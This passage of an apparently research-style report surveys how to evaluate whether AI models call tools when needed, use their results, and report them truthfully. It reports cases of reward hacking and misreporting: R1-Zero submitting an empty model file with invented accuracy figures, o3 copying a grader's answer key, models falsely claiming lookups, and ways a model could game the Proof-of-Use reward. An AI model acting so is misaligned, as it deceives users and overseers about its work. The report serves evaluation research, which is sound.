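Most of these exploits are only partly tool misuse in the sense of this report. When o3 copied the grader's list of identifiers, for example, its answer did depend on what the tool returned, but the tool had returned an answer key. In another case, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the program that checked submissions, found that the program didn't open the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. This fails on truthful report, but the main fault is that R1-Zero skipped the work, rather than that it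 made a call it didn't need. The benchmark doesn't count idle calls, and it wouldn't flag a model that used a browser as a calculator.

Thaman also tested a hardened environment that restricted which files the models could read, protected the grading code and checked each step more strictly. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs on average, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. On harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took longer to complete honestly, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models.

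Hardening works without retraining because it removes shortcuts or makes them harder to use. A developer could do something similar for calculator hacking by having the browser reject sums and refer the model to a calculator. That would stop the misuse of the browser, but the model could still call the calculator unnecessarily or tell the user it had looked the answer up.

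## Comparisons with and without the tool: was the call needed?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the zoom tool and once without it, so they could tell which of their models' calls had helped. The same comparison works on finished models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.5, because it requires only their answers. In the fullest version, researchers run each question three times: without the tool, with a forced call, and with the model free to choose. The first run shows whether the model needed the tool. Comparing the first two runs shows how much the tool changed the answer, and the third shows whether the model called it on the right questions.

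### Toolformer's test for each call

An early version of this comparison served to choose training data. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a small language model to use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a question-answering system and Wikipedia search. They took ordinary web text, had the model propose calls at various points in it, and ran the calls. They then kept a call only if its result made the next few words easier to predict:

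L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L is the prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next words a higher probability. L⁺ is the loss when the model is given the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without the result, and τ is a margin the researchers set for each tool.

Suppose a text says that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, and the model proposes a calculator call just before "29". If the result raises the probability of "29" from 10% to 80%, the loss on that token falls by ln 8 (about 2.08). The first token after the call carries a third of the weight, so if nothing else changes, the weighted total loss falls by 0.69. The call passes if the margin τ is 0.5 but not if it is 1. In practice, 3,680 examples with calculator calls passed at a margin of 0.5, but only 138 passed at 2.

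L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but an empty result. The second loss rules out calls whose wording gives the answer away, so a call passes only if the result itself helps. An unnecessary call would normally fail, but not always. For a text about catching a "fast train to success", the model searched Wikipedia and got a passage about a song from 1971, which lowered the loss by 0.92 despite being useless.

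The trained model was somewhat selective. When it called a tool only if a call was its most likely next step, it did so for 40.3% of one set of factual questions. It got 44.3% of the remaining questions right, compared with 34.9% of all the questions when it couldn't make calls, so it was mostly calling tools on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Schick and colleagues improved overall accuracy by making the model call tools more readily, but it then used one for 98.1% of the questions and was no longer selective in this way. Their filter also ignored the resources a call used.

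Later training on outcomes alone doesn't test each call this way. The filter would be hard to carry over because it needs the correct next words in advance, and a model working on a new task has to write those words itself.

### Need, utility and affordability

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough three-way comparison. It defines a tool as needed when the model fails to reach an acceptable score without it. The tool's utility is the score with a forced call minus the score without the tool, so it can be negative. A call is affordable if the gain justifies the cost. If the model can make only K calls, it should use them on the K questions with the largest gains.

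They tested six open models and GPT-5.5 on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. In the main search task, each model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. Its score was the share of its claims that GPT-4o judged true after checking the web. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5 and, in brackets, the share of questions on which it called the tool. The last column gives the score the model would have had if it had called the tool only where this turned out to help.

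| Task | No tool | Forced call | Free choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: describing names and terms | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Search: questions from real users | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
| Search: short factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| Calculator: word problems with large numbers | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 (4%) |
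| Calculator: multiplying several numbers | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |
| Calculator: squaring very large numbers | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) |

(The final 100% looks like an error, since a model that is right 81% of the time without the calculator could gain from it on only 19% of the questions.)

In the first row, always searching raised the average score by only 0.01, because it improved some answers and made others worse. GPT-5.5 searched almost as often as the ideal policy, but its average score was no higher than if it had never searched.

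The gap between 0.85 and 0.94 probably overstates how badly GPT-5.5 chose. The ideal policy takes the better of two scores for each question. GPT-5.5's answers varied randomly from run to run, so taking the better of two would raise the average even if search had no effect. Running each question several times in each condition would show how much of the gap is due to chance. Wu and colleagues call the ideal score an upper bound, since no model could know both outcomes in advance. They also limited every answer to 512 tokens, which they say may understate the value of tools for models that can reason longer.

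### When a call makes the answer worse

The harm from unnecessary searches is clearest in the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Without search, 150 of its 500 descriptions were already good, and forced search moved 32% of those into a lower score band. Forced search also moved 44% of the other 350, which had scored low or middling, into a higher band.

One of the terms was "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the colour, and every claim it made was judged true. When it searched, it got pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about an American women's team. It then wrote about football, and its score fell to 0.58. The search worked, but it led the model from a subject it knew well to one where it made mistakes.

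Some of the 32% may be due to chance, because an answer in the top band can't move up, so any random variation counts as harm. Harm was also less common on other measures. Among answers with a perfect score for completeness, 11.4% did worse with search, as did 8.5% of those with a perfect score for relevance.

A calculator can also make a model less accurate. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B solved 18% of the word problems alone but only 2% when it had to use the calculator, mostly because it used the tool badly. When the calculator was optional, the model still called it 97% of the time.

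GPT-OSS-120B chose more carefully when to search, but it still made unnecessary searches and skipped useful ones. In a repeat of the description task with a different search engine, it searched for 144 of the 500 terms. Searching improved the answer for 79 of them and didn't for the other 65. It would also have helped with 94 terms that the model didn't search for, a larger group of mistakes that a count of unnecessary calls would have missed.

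Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help with each question, without mentioning a particular tool. The models' answers didn't reliably match their behavior. GPT-5.5 sometimes made a call after indicating that it needed no help. Limiting the budget didn't make models choose well either. When the instructions gave the price of a search and the number of calls remaining, most models searched less as the price rose but still tended to overspend. When models had to work out for themselves how many calls they had left, they failed to control their spending.

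### Reading need from a model's hidden states

A model's own account of whether it needs help may be less informative than its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing a question. For each of the six open models, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether the model needed help. When searches were limited to 40% of the terms, using the classifier to choose which terms to search raised one Qwen3 model's score from 0.74 to 0.78.

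This comparison favours the classifier because it could rank all 500 terms before making any calls, while the model's own policy used up its calls on the first terms it chose to search for. The classifier made some results worse. Mistral's model scored 0.51 on the word problems when it made its own decisions and called the calculator 5% of the time. When the classifier decided, the model called the calculator 43% of the time and scored 0.43. The score probably fell because the model, though it often needed help, used the calculator badly. Forcing it to call the calculator every time lowered its score to 0.28.

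Classifiers that predicted utility directly were less reliable. Need depends only on the model and the question, but predicting utility also requires predicting the tool's result and whether the model will use it well.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report a much stronger signal. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments that test whether a model can do a calculation, knows a fact, or can follow a procedure without losing track. Each environment has three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be to name the capital of France, and a hard one to answer a question about an invented organisation that appears only in the tool's documents. Without tools, the six open models they tested solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones.

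When the models had tools, they used them on almost every task. Llama 3.3 made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary hardly changed this. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut calls by 0.46 per task and accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, because the models skipped calls they needed.

Some models did worse when asked to reason first about whether they needed a tool. The smaller Llama model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never made a valid call.

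Sun and colleagues then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states just before it started its answer. Given one task that needed the tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked the first higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Their method uses the probe's prediction to write the first sentence of the reply, saying whether the model needs a tool. The model continues from there and can still decide differently.

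On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on the 15 environments that don't require a chain of calls. But the smaller Llama model lost 9.8 points, while the larger one gained 5.2. The researchers found that both models partly ignored the opening sentence.

The paper's title overstates the result a little. The probe, trained on 900 labelled tasks, shows that the hidden states contain information about whether a tool is needed, but not that the model can use this information when deciding whether to call one. The signal may also be weaker outside a benchmark with such clear levels of difficulty. On the descriptions of real names and terms, Wu and colleagues' classifiers ranked pairs correctly only 55% to 80% of the time, where 50% is guessing. These classifiers used only the last layer of each model, while the probe used every layer, but that probably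 isn't the main reason for the lower scores, because a probe limited to the last layer still scored 86% to 93% on When2Tool. On more realistic search questions, Sun and colleagues did cut one model's searches by up to 56% without losing accuracy, after training a new probe on half of each dataset.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) may explain why models call tools so readily. It traces the decision to a direction in the hidden states. The instructions and tool descriptions around a request create a tendency to make a call, and the meaning of the request can suppress it. If so, a model may make an unnecessary call because the request failed to suppress this tendency, not because the model judged that it needed the tool.

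### Unnecessary web searches

*The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie et al., AAMAS 2026) tested ten models on 1,500 questions on subjects from finance to medicine. It counted a search as unnecessary if the model already knew enough to answer. The rate of unnecessary searches ranged from 24.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 52.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. All ten models are now old, and the three-page paper doesn't explain how the researchers determined what each model knew, so the order of the models is more informative than the exact rates.

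Models that made unnecessary searches more often also tended to adopt more of the false information they retrieved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted 28.0% of it, and Llama 3.1 70B adopted 67.7%. An unnecessary search can therefore waste money and also lead a model to replace correct information it already had with false information.

Guo and colleagues also trained models by comparing answers to the same question with and without the tool. They penalised tool use if the two answers were identical and rewarded it otherwise. After training on 10,000 such pairs, a Qwen2.5 model's rate of unnecessary searches fell by 7.2 percentage points, from 47.3%. This method is more selective than the earlier training experiments, which penalised every call. But the rule as they describe it rewards any search that changes the answer, including one that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Checking which answer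 was correct would fix that.

### Better answers with weaker reasoning

A tool can also improve the answer while making the reasoning worse. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls this tool-induced myopia, meaning that a model with a tool narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. In the paper's example, a model has to find the smallest possible value of an expression with four variables. Without code, the model looks for the minimum by mathematical argument, but with code it tries many values, finds nothing below 2/3 and declares 2/3 the minimum. The answer is correct, but trying values doesn't prove that no smaller value exists.

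To measure this, the researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged Python to be helpful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter. Besides accuracy, they used three measures of reasoning, applied only to problems with a correct final answer:

- Win rate: how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the reasoning from one version of the model over the other's.
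- Miss rate: the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution left out.
- Step accuracy: a score from a separate model trained to spot mistaken steps.

| Average over seven models | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.6% | 43.3% |
| Win rate | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Miss rate | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Step accuracy | 76.7% | 71.1% |

The differences in reasoning are modest, and not all the models followed the pattern. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 19.3 points in accuracy with code, and the judge also slightly preferred its reasoning with code. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4's version with code 58.6% of the time.

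The results also don't correspond well to how often each model used the tool. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems. GPT-4.1-mini ran it on only 16.4%, yet it had the largest gap in favor of the version without code, which the judge preferred 58.6% of the time. If GPT-4.1-mini's two versions were evenly matched wherever the model ran no code, and the version without code won every other comparison, its win rate would still be only 58.2%. The model may have run code more often on the problems it answered correctly, but calls alone seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Having the tool available may have changed how the model wrote even when it didn't use it.

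Fatahi Bayat and colleagues have better evidence from within individual models. In most of them, all three measures of reasoning got worse as the number of calls rose. But harder problems probably lead to both more calls and weaker reasoning, so this doesn't establish that the calls weakened the reasoning. The researchers also read 70 solutions that had scored badly on the other measures, ten from each model, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. Because of how these solutions were chosen, the problem is presumably much less common overall.

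It seems possible to reduce this effect. Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code and its output only as helpful hints raised its win rate against the version without code from 45.6% to 52.7%, but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training it to prefer solutions with fuller reasoning raised the win rate to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%, though its step accuracy stayed below that of the version without code.

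Whether this matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs only the number is better off with the code, but a student who wants a proof is not, nor is anyone who mistakes a numerical search for a proof.

### Double-checks and false accounts

Comparing scores can't distinguish an unnecessary call from a sensible double-check. GPT-5.5 got 99% of the multiplication problems right without a calculator, but used one on 66% of them. Nearly all those calls were unnecessary in hindsight, but calling the calculator every time would have been reasonable, because it was free and the model couldn't predict which 1% it would get wrong.

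Forced calls raised the average from 0.99 to 1.00, which reflects the benefit of double-checking. Labels on individual calls don't capture this benefit, and training on them could discourage checking. The rule that Guo and colleagues used penalises a search whenever the answer stays the same, as it does when a model checks a fact and finds that it was right.

The scores also don't measure whether the model described the call truthfully. In the hotel example, the misleading browser run and the honest calculator run would get the same scores. Both calls would count as unnecessary if the model could do the sum alone, or as needed and useful if it couldn't.

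A higher score with the tool doesn't prove that the tool's result caused the improvement. A forced call also changes the instructions and adds a step before the answer, and either could affect what the model writes. Schick and colleagues controlled for this by including a call with an empty result in their comparison, but the three-way design has no such control.

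## Tests that change what the tool returns: was the result used?

To test whether a model used a tool's result, researchers can change the result and keep everything else the same. If the model's reasoning and answer don't change, they probably didn't depend on the result. This test is more direct than comparing scores with and without the tool, which can't show whether the model used what the tool returned.

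### A false price for the hotel

In the hotel example, a researcher can save the attempt up to the price search, change the price in the result from 148 euros to 160, and let the model continue. A model that relies on the page will give a total of 3,680 euros instead of 3,404. A model that still reports a current rate of 148 euros didn't use the page, and probably took the price from the user's question.

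One run of each version isn't enough, because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose the researcher runs each version 100 times, and the total differs from 3,404 in 5 runs with the true page and 65 runs with the false one. The false price then accounts for about 60 of those 65 changes.

A model can also notice the change and still give the original total, for example if it sees that the page contradicts the user, searches again and finds 148 on another site. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, argues that a test must therefore track what was corrupted, what evidence became available afterwards and which answer the agent adopted. Counting extra calls isn't enough, because an agent may consult the same bad source again. *SSCBench* (2026) applies a similar check to simulated retail and airline tasks, recording whether contrary evidence arrived before the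 agent first relied on the false fact.

### Tool-call hacking

Ma and colleagues define tool-call hacking as earning high training rewards through valid tool calls and correct answers when the model's reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools returned. They describe two symptoms. The first is that the model overuses one tool or one pattern of calls, and the second is that its reasoning and answers stay the same after a meaningful change to the results. Only the second matches the definition directly, because a model that uses nothing but web search may still base its reasoning and answers on the results.

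Ma and colleagues argue that a model can ignore search results unnoticed more easily than the output of code or mathematical tools. A program's output is often the answer itself, so a failure usually shows up as a wrong value or an error, whereas a search result is evidence that the model has to interpret and combine with other evidence. They therefore left code and mathematical tools out of their study.

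GPT-5.1's calculator hacking might not count under this definition, because the model may well have used the number that the browser returned.

Ma and colleagues' main evidence comes from DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent trained with the usual rewards for format and correct answers. They retrained it with the same tools as their own agent, including web search, a browser and a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them). The retrained agent, DeepResearcher+, made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser. Web search returned page titles, addresses and short snippets, so the agent rarely opened the pages themselves. That is a poor way to do research, but it doesn't show that the agent ignored the snippets.

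Another trial comes closer to the definition. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of tool results with the single word "content" but kept the surrounding format. DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information it needed. Ma and colleagues' own agent marked the result as unhelpful and decided to try another tool. The researchers print one reasoning step from each agent as an example and say that the contrast holds across queries, but they don't report how often the failure occurs.

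### How Proof-of-Use scores an attempt

Ma and colleagues trained their agent with Proof-of-Use, a method that requires the agent to state whether each tool result was helpful and to cite the passages it will use. The reward averages scores for citations, sensitivity to evidence and the answer.

The citation score gives +1 for each valid statement of this kind and −1 for each invalid one, averaged over the attempt.

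The sensitivity score tests whether the model's verdict on a result changes when the evidence does:

R = s·(q′ − q)

Here q is the probability the model assigns to "yes, this was helpful" after seeing the real result, and q′ is that probability after the system alters the result. If the model answered yes, the system replaces the cited passages with off-topic text and sets s to −1. The reward is then 0.7 if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, but only 0.05 if it falls to 0.85. If the model answered no, the system replaces one passage with invented text that looks relevant and sets s to +1, so the reward is 0.5 if the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The main experiments tested one step per attempt. Testing two made training more stable and improved final performance.

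The answer score combines two judgements by language models:

R_a = α·R_support + (1 − α)·R_correct

R_support measures how well the cited passages support the answer, and R_correct measures whether the answer is right. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, α is high, so the model can still earn reward for following its evidence. The weight then shifts towards correctness as the model improves:

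α = σ(κ(τ − c))

In this formula, c is a running average of correctness, τ is the value of c at which the two judgements count equally, and κ sets how sharply the weight shifts between them. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If τ were 0.5 and κ were 10, α would be 0.88 at an average correctness of 0.3 and 0.12 at 0.7. When the researchers removed the support judgement, training became unstable and often collapsed.

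A badly formatted attempt gets −1 overall. The citation score's built-in bonus for calling a tool can be large. Late in training, when α is close to 0, a correct answer from memory gets about a third of a point. The same answer after one search with a valid statement gets at least about two thirds, unless the sensitivity score is negative.

### Higher scores, but not a measure of dependence

On 2Wiki, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, a language model judge gave the Proof-of-Use agent a score of 78.0 and DeepResearcher+ a score of 67.4. On F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, they scored 68.3 and 61.2. The judge also scored the Proof-of-Use agent 4.2 to 8.5 points higher on the other six sets of questions.

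Ma and colleagues also added an irrelevant tool to a biomedical test. Their agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell further, from 38.9 to 31.8.

The reward may not explain the whole improvement, because the Proof-of-Use agent first learned from examples written by GPT-5. An agent trained only on those examples scored 41.9 on 2Wiki, so imitation alone wasn't enough to produce the improvement, but it may have given reinforcement learning a better start.

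More accurate answers also don't prove that the agent relied more on its searches. Ma and colleagues trained it on questions from 2Wiki and a similar set, HotpotQA. *DeepStress* (2026) reports that search agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly when every relevant document they received was false. It concludes that anyone who evaluates search agents on HotpotQA should also test them without search. In such a test, *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind the Proof-of-Use agent, could answer about 20% of HotpotQA questions and 25% of 2Wiki questions from memory.

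### Image agents that crop the wrong place

Researchers have measured dependence more thoroughly in models that zoom in on parts of a picture. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with the simpler question of whether the crop showed the object that the user asked about. They had GPT-4o inspect the crops that agents made while answering questions from V\*, a benchmark about small objects in large images. At least one crop showed a relevant object in 57% of the correct answers from an agent called DeepEyes, and in 43% of those from another agent, Pixel-Reasoner.

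A relevant crop could still go unused, so Hou and colleagues also altered the crops and checked whether the agents' behaviour changed. They included their own agent, CodeV, which they had rewarded for crops that contained useful evidence. The table shows how often each agent's behaviour changed when the researchers replaced its crops with random parts of the same image.

| Agent | Reasoning changed | Later tool calls changed | Answer changed |
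|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 5.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 28.3% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| CodeV | 82.7% | 44.5% | 8.9% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tools. Its reasoning clearly responded to the crops, but its answer stayed the same in more than nine out of ten attempts. They found that CodeV often switched to reasoning without the crop and reached the same answer. Checking only the answers would have missed most of the difference between CodeV and the other agents.

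Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, found that DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner also depended little on their image crops. Replacing the crops with the wrong parts of the image lowered accuracy on V\* by only 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Inserting mistakes into the models' written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.1 and 8.2 points.

This comparison probably understates how much the crops mattered, because the researchers changed the crops but kept the written reasoning fixed. Suppose a model zooms in on a flag and writes "the flag is red". Swapping the crop afterwards doesn't remove that sentence, so the model may still answer "red" even if it learned the colour from the original crop.

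### When a wrong crop derails the model

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided this problem by replacing each crop as it came back and letting the model respond to the replacement. They tested six agents. On V\*, the scores of DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and Thyme changed by about two percentage points or less. The other three agents, including the two in this table, lost 48 to 64 points.

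| Agent | Accuracy without the tool | With real crops | With random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B clearly read their crops. But they could answer more than 80% of the questions without crops, so missing evidence can't explain most of the fall in accuracy. The models often noticed that a crop was wrong and asked for another, and Mini-o3 reached its call limit in 84.8% of attempts. Forcing the models to answer at the limit recovered some of the lost accuracy, though they still did much worse than with real crops. A large fall in accuracy therefore shows that a model reacts to its tool's results, but not how much those results normally help.

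Wang, Peng and colleagues measured how much a single crop helped by comparing a probability gap after a real crop and after a random one. The gap is the probability the model gave to the correct answer minus the probability it gave to the most likely wrong one.

For DeepEyes, a real crop widened the gap by 0.412 on average, but a random crop widened it by 0.359. Most of the benefit therefore came from making a call, regardless of what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop widened the gap by 0.200 and a random one by only 0.001. Comparisons with and without the tool usually lack this random-crop control.

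The researchers then sorted each agent's attempts by how it had used the tool. They put 72.8% of DeepEyes's attempts, 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 34.6% of Mini-o3's in a group they call "Calling Without Looking". The name doesn't fit every case, because the group includes attempts in which the model strongly favoured the correct answer before its first call. Such attempts were the main reason for Qwen3-VL-8B's high figure, and some of those calls may have been reasonable checks.

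They suspect that rewarding only the final answer causes these habits, but they present this as a hypothesis.

### Search agents with altered facts

Text-based search agents seem to depend on their results much more. Cheng and colleagues took questions that an agent had searched for and answered correctly, and replaced a fact that contained the answer. They tested models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters trained with Search-R1, a method that mainly rewards correct answers. The models kept their original answer only 4.9% and 4.6% of the time on questions that people had typed into Google, and 5.8% and 5.0% of the time on 2Wiki.

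This is evidence against a strong version of Ma and colleagues' claim, in which training on correct answers generally leads search agents to ignore what they find. The same models kept their answers slightly more often before this training, when the researchers only prompted them to search. But small models know fewer answers than larger ones, so they have to rely on search more.

The test also doesn't show that every search was useful. The smaller Search-R1 model made 3.3 searches per question, and just one of them may have supplied the fact it needed. The agent that Cheng and colleagues trained with their own method made 2.1 searches per question and was more accurate.

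An answer can also change because the model guesses when the evidence is missing, and that model may still pass a test that looks only for changed answers. Often the best response is to admit that the answer is unknown. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested for this by deleting the key evidence. Before Search-R1 training, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, that had fallen to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run. The result resembles the trial with the word "content", but here the rate was measured.

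### Too much dependence

In many cases, a model should reject what a tool returns. Suppose the calculator in the hotel example gives 3,574 for 23 × 148, which is 5% too high. A model that reports 3,574 has used the result, but its answer is wrong, and it could have done the multiplication itself.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this test. They gave 14 models arithmetic problems and a tool for running code, then altered the numbers the tool returned by 1% to 100%, sometimes also reversing the sign. They also inserted plausible false answers into web search results and false claims into summaries from a second AI model.

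| Tool | Adopted the false result | Adopted it on questions answered correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second AI model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code runner | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models varied widely around these averages. On problems they could solve alone, OpenAI's GPT models adopted the false code results about half the time or more, while Muse Glimmer did so only 4.7% of the time. In a smaller test of web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the false answers.

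In one case, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading altered search results. Some models questioned a false result in their reasoning, or even wrote down the correct value, but still gave the user the false one without a warning. Telling the models to verify results reduced the problem with all three tools and had little effect on accuracy when the results were correct.

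These models followed false search results more often than false code results. That doesn't settle whether search tools are easier to ignore, as Ma and colleagues argue, because a model that rejects a false sum may have read it and spotted the mistake.

### Citations added after the answer

A model can add a citation to an answer it has already settled on, so a citation doesn't always show where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause the model to make it. If a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then finds and cites a page that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful, because the model didn't get its answer from that page.

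The test used Command R+, a model designed to answer questions from documents. Its standard procedure is to write an answer without citations and then a version with them, so it can add citations to an answer it has already written.

The researchers took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to other documents without any supporting facts. They then asked the model the same questions. When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the researchers had chosen that document at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

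Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% is how often one kind of planted phrase led to a citation, so it doesn't show that the model added 57% of its ordinary citations afterwards. The experiment also covers only one model, which is now old, but it does show that matching words can be enough to lead to a citation.

### Checking what the model already knew

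The main objection to these tests is that a good tool call doesn't always change the answer. A model might be fairly confident of a medicine's dose and look it up anyway because a mistake would be dangerous. If the source gives the same dose, the answer stays the same. Replacing the source with a blank page might not change the answer either, since the model could still give its original dose. The test would then count the result as unused, even though the check was sensible.

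One reply is that a model really checking its answer should respond when the source disagrees. If the source gave a different dose, the model should look for another source, explain the conflict or change its answer. Any of these would show that it had read the result. If it instead told the user that the source confirmed its answer, the call only made the answer look checked.

The test needs a result that contradicts the model, and researchers should look at more than the final answer. The random crops that Wang, Peng and colleagues used were mostly irrelevant to the question rather than contradictory, so we can't tell from them whether Qwen3-VL-8B would have noticed a crop that proved it wrong.

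Researchers can also avoid the problem by testing only questions that the model can't answer without the tool. Sethi and colleagues did this with invented bank accounts, products and patients, so no model could have learned the values in training. Invented facts make the test cleaner, but they leave out cases where a model uses a tool to check something it already knows.

Cheng and colleagues built a similar distinction into their reward. They estimate d, the chance that deleting the search results would change the answer, and b, the chance that the model could have answered without searching. A correct answer after a search earns a bonus proportional to d × (1 − b). If d is 0.9, this product is 0.81 when the model probably doesn't know the answer (b = 0.1), but only 0.09 when it probably does (b = 0.9). A correct answer without a search earns a bonus proportional to b.

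This removes much of the incentive to search only for appearance's sake, and the resulting agent did search less. But it also leaves the model little incentive to check an answer when its confidence is fairly high. That may be acceptable for trivia, where a mistake does little harm, but not for a medicine's dose.

### Could a model learn to pass the test?

A model could probably learn to satisfy the Proof-of-Use reward without relying on its evidence. The sensitivity score depends on whether the model calls a result helpful, rather than on its later reasoning or answer. Ma and colleagues alter a helpful result by replacing it with text on another subject, so a model could learn to call any on-topic passage helpful, cite it and then answer from memory.

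In the hotel example, such a model might give "helpful" a probability of 0.95 for the hotel's page and 0.05 for an article about penguins, earning a sensitivity score of 0.9. It would also get full marks for citations, and for support if the page showed 148 euros. But if the page showed 160 euros, the model could still call it helpful and answer 3,404. The sensitivity score doesn't test for this, because a page with a different price is still on topic.

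Ma and colleagues report no sign that their agent learned this trick. But their trial with the word "content" wouldn't have revealed it, since an agent that only checked the topic would reject that word too. A better test would change the facts in relevant passages and measure how often the agent's answer changed to match.

Other rewards for using evidence have had similar weaknesses. Liu, Pan and colleagues rewarded a model when its crops contained enough information to answer the question. Without a limit on size, the model learned to make very large crops, sometimes of the whole image. They fixed this by giving more reward for smaller crops that were still sufficient.

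A detector can also become outdated as the model changes. Cheng and colleagues use a detector that estimates, from the model's hidden states, how much an answer depends on the search results. They measured how often it ranked an answer that depended on the results above one that didn't, where guessing would score 50%. After 150 training updates, a detector left unchanged scored about 60%, compared with 88% to 89% for one retrained regularly. A reward based on the old detector would therefore have been unreliable, although this doesn't show that the model had learned to fool it.

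Scoring the answer instead of the verdict would close the gap in Proof-of-Use, but a model could then pass by copying whatever its tools returned. Such a model would correctly change the hotel's total when the page showed a new price, but it would also repeat a calculator's mistake. To detect copying, a test needs some altered results that the model should follow and others that it knows enough to reject.

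Researchers can also test a model with a method they didn't use in training. Hou and colleagues never altered tool results while they trained CodeV, so it can't have learned its stronger reactions to altered crops specifically for that test. Cheng and colleagues trained their agent with estimates of what would happen if they deleted its search results, then tested it by replacing facts in the results. On Google users' questions, the agent kept its original answer 3.4% of the time with the smaller model and 2.8% with the larger one, compared with 4.9% and 4.6% for Search-R1.

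## What an evaluation of tool-call purpose would have to check

Altering a tool's results tests only whether a model used them, so GPT-5.1 could have passed such a test by copying the number the browser returned. To catch calculator hacking, an evaluation also has to check whether the call fit the tool's purpose and whether the reply matches the call. It has to cover many conversations, because calculator hacking can be as rare as it was in GPT-5.4, for example, where it occurred in only about one reply in 2,800.

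### A test for each property

An evaluator can test all five properties from the same record of an attempt. The record has to include the user's request, the operator's rules, the final reply, and the input and full result of every call, which default logs leave out. The evaluator also needs to be able to restart an attempt from just before a result arrived and substitute a different result.

| Property | Data to log | Test | Pass criterion | Likely error |
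|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Question and correct answer | Have the model answer many times without the tool | It fails too often for the task at hand | Treats a sensible double-check as waste |
| Fit | Each tool's intended jobs; each call's input | Sort the inputs by the kind of job they do | The tool is meant for that job, or no better tool was available | Rejects a reasonable use that nobody listed |
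| Dependence | Each result; a restart point | Substitute a false result and continue | The model follows a false result it can't check and questions one it can | Mistakes chance variation for an effect |
| Truthful report | Final reply; all calls | Match each claim about tools to a call | Every claim describes what a call did | Misses what the reply only implies |
| Permission | User's request; operator's rules | Compare each call and its purpose with the rules | No forbidden call, and no required call missing | Misreads a vague rule |

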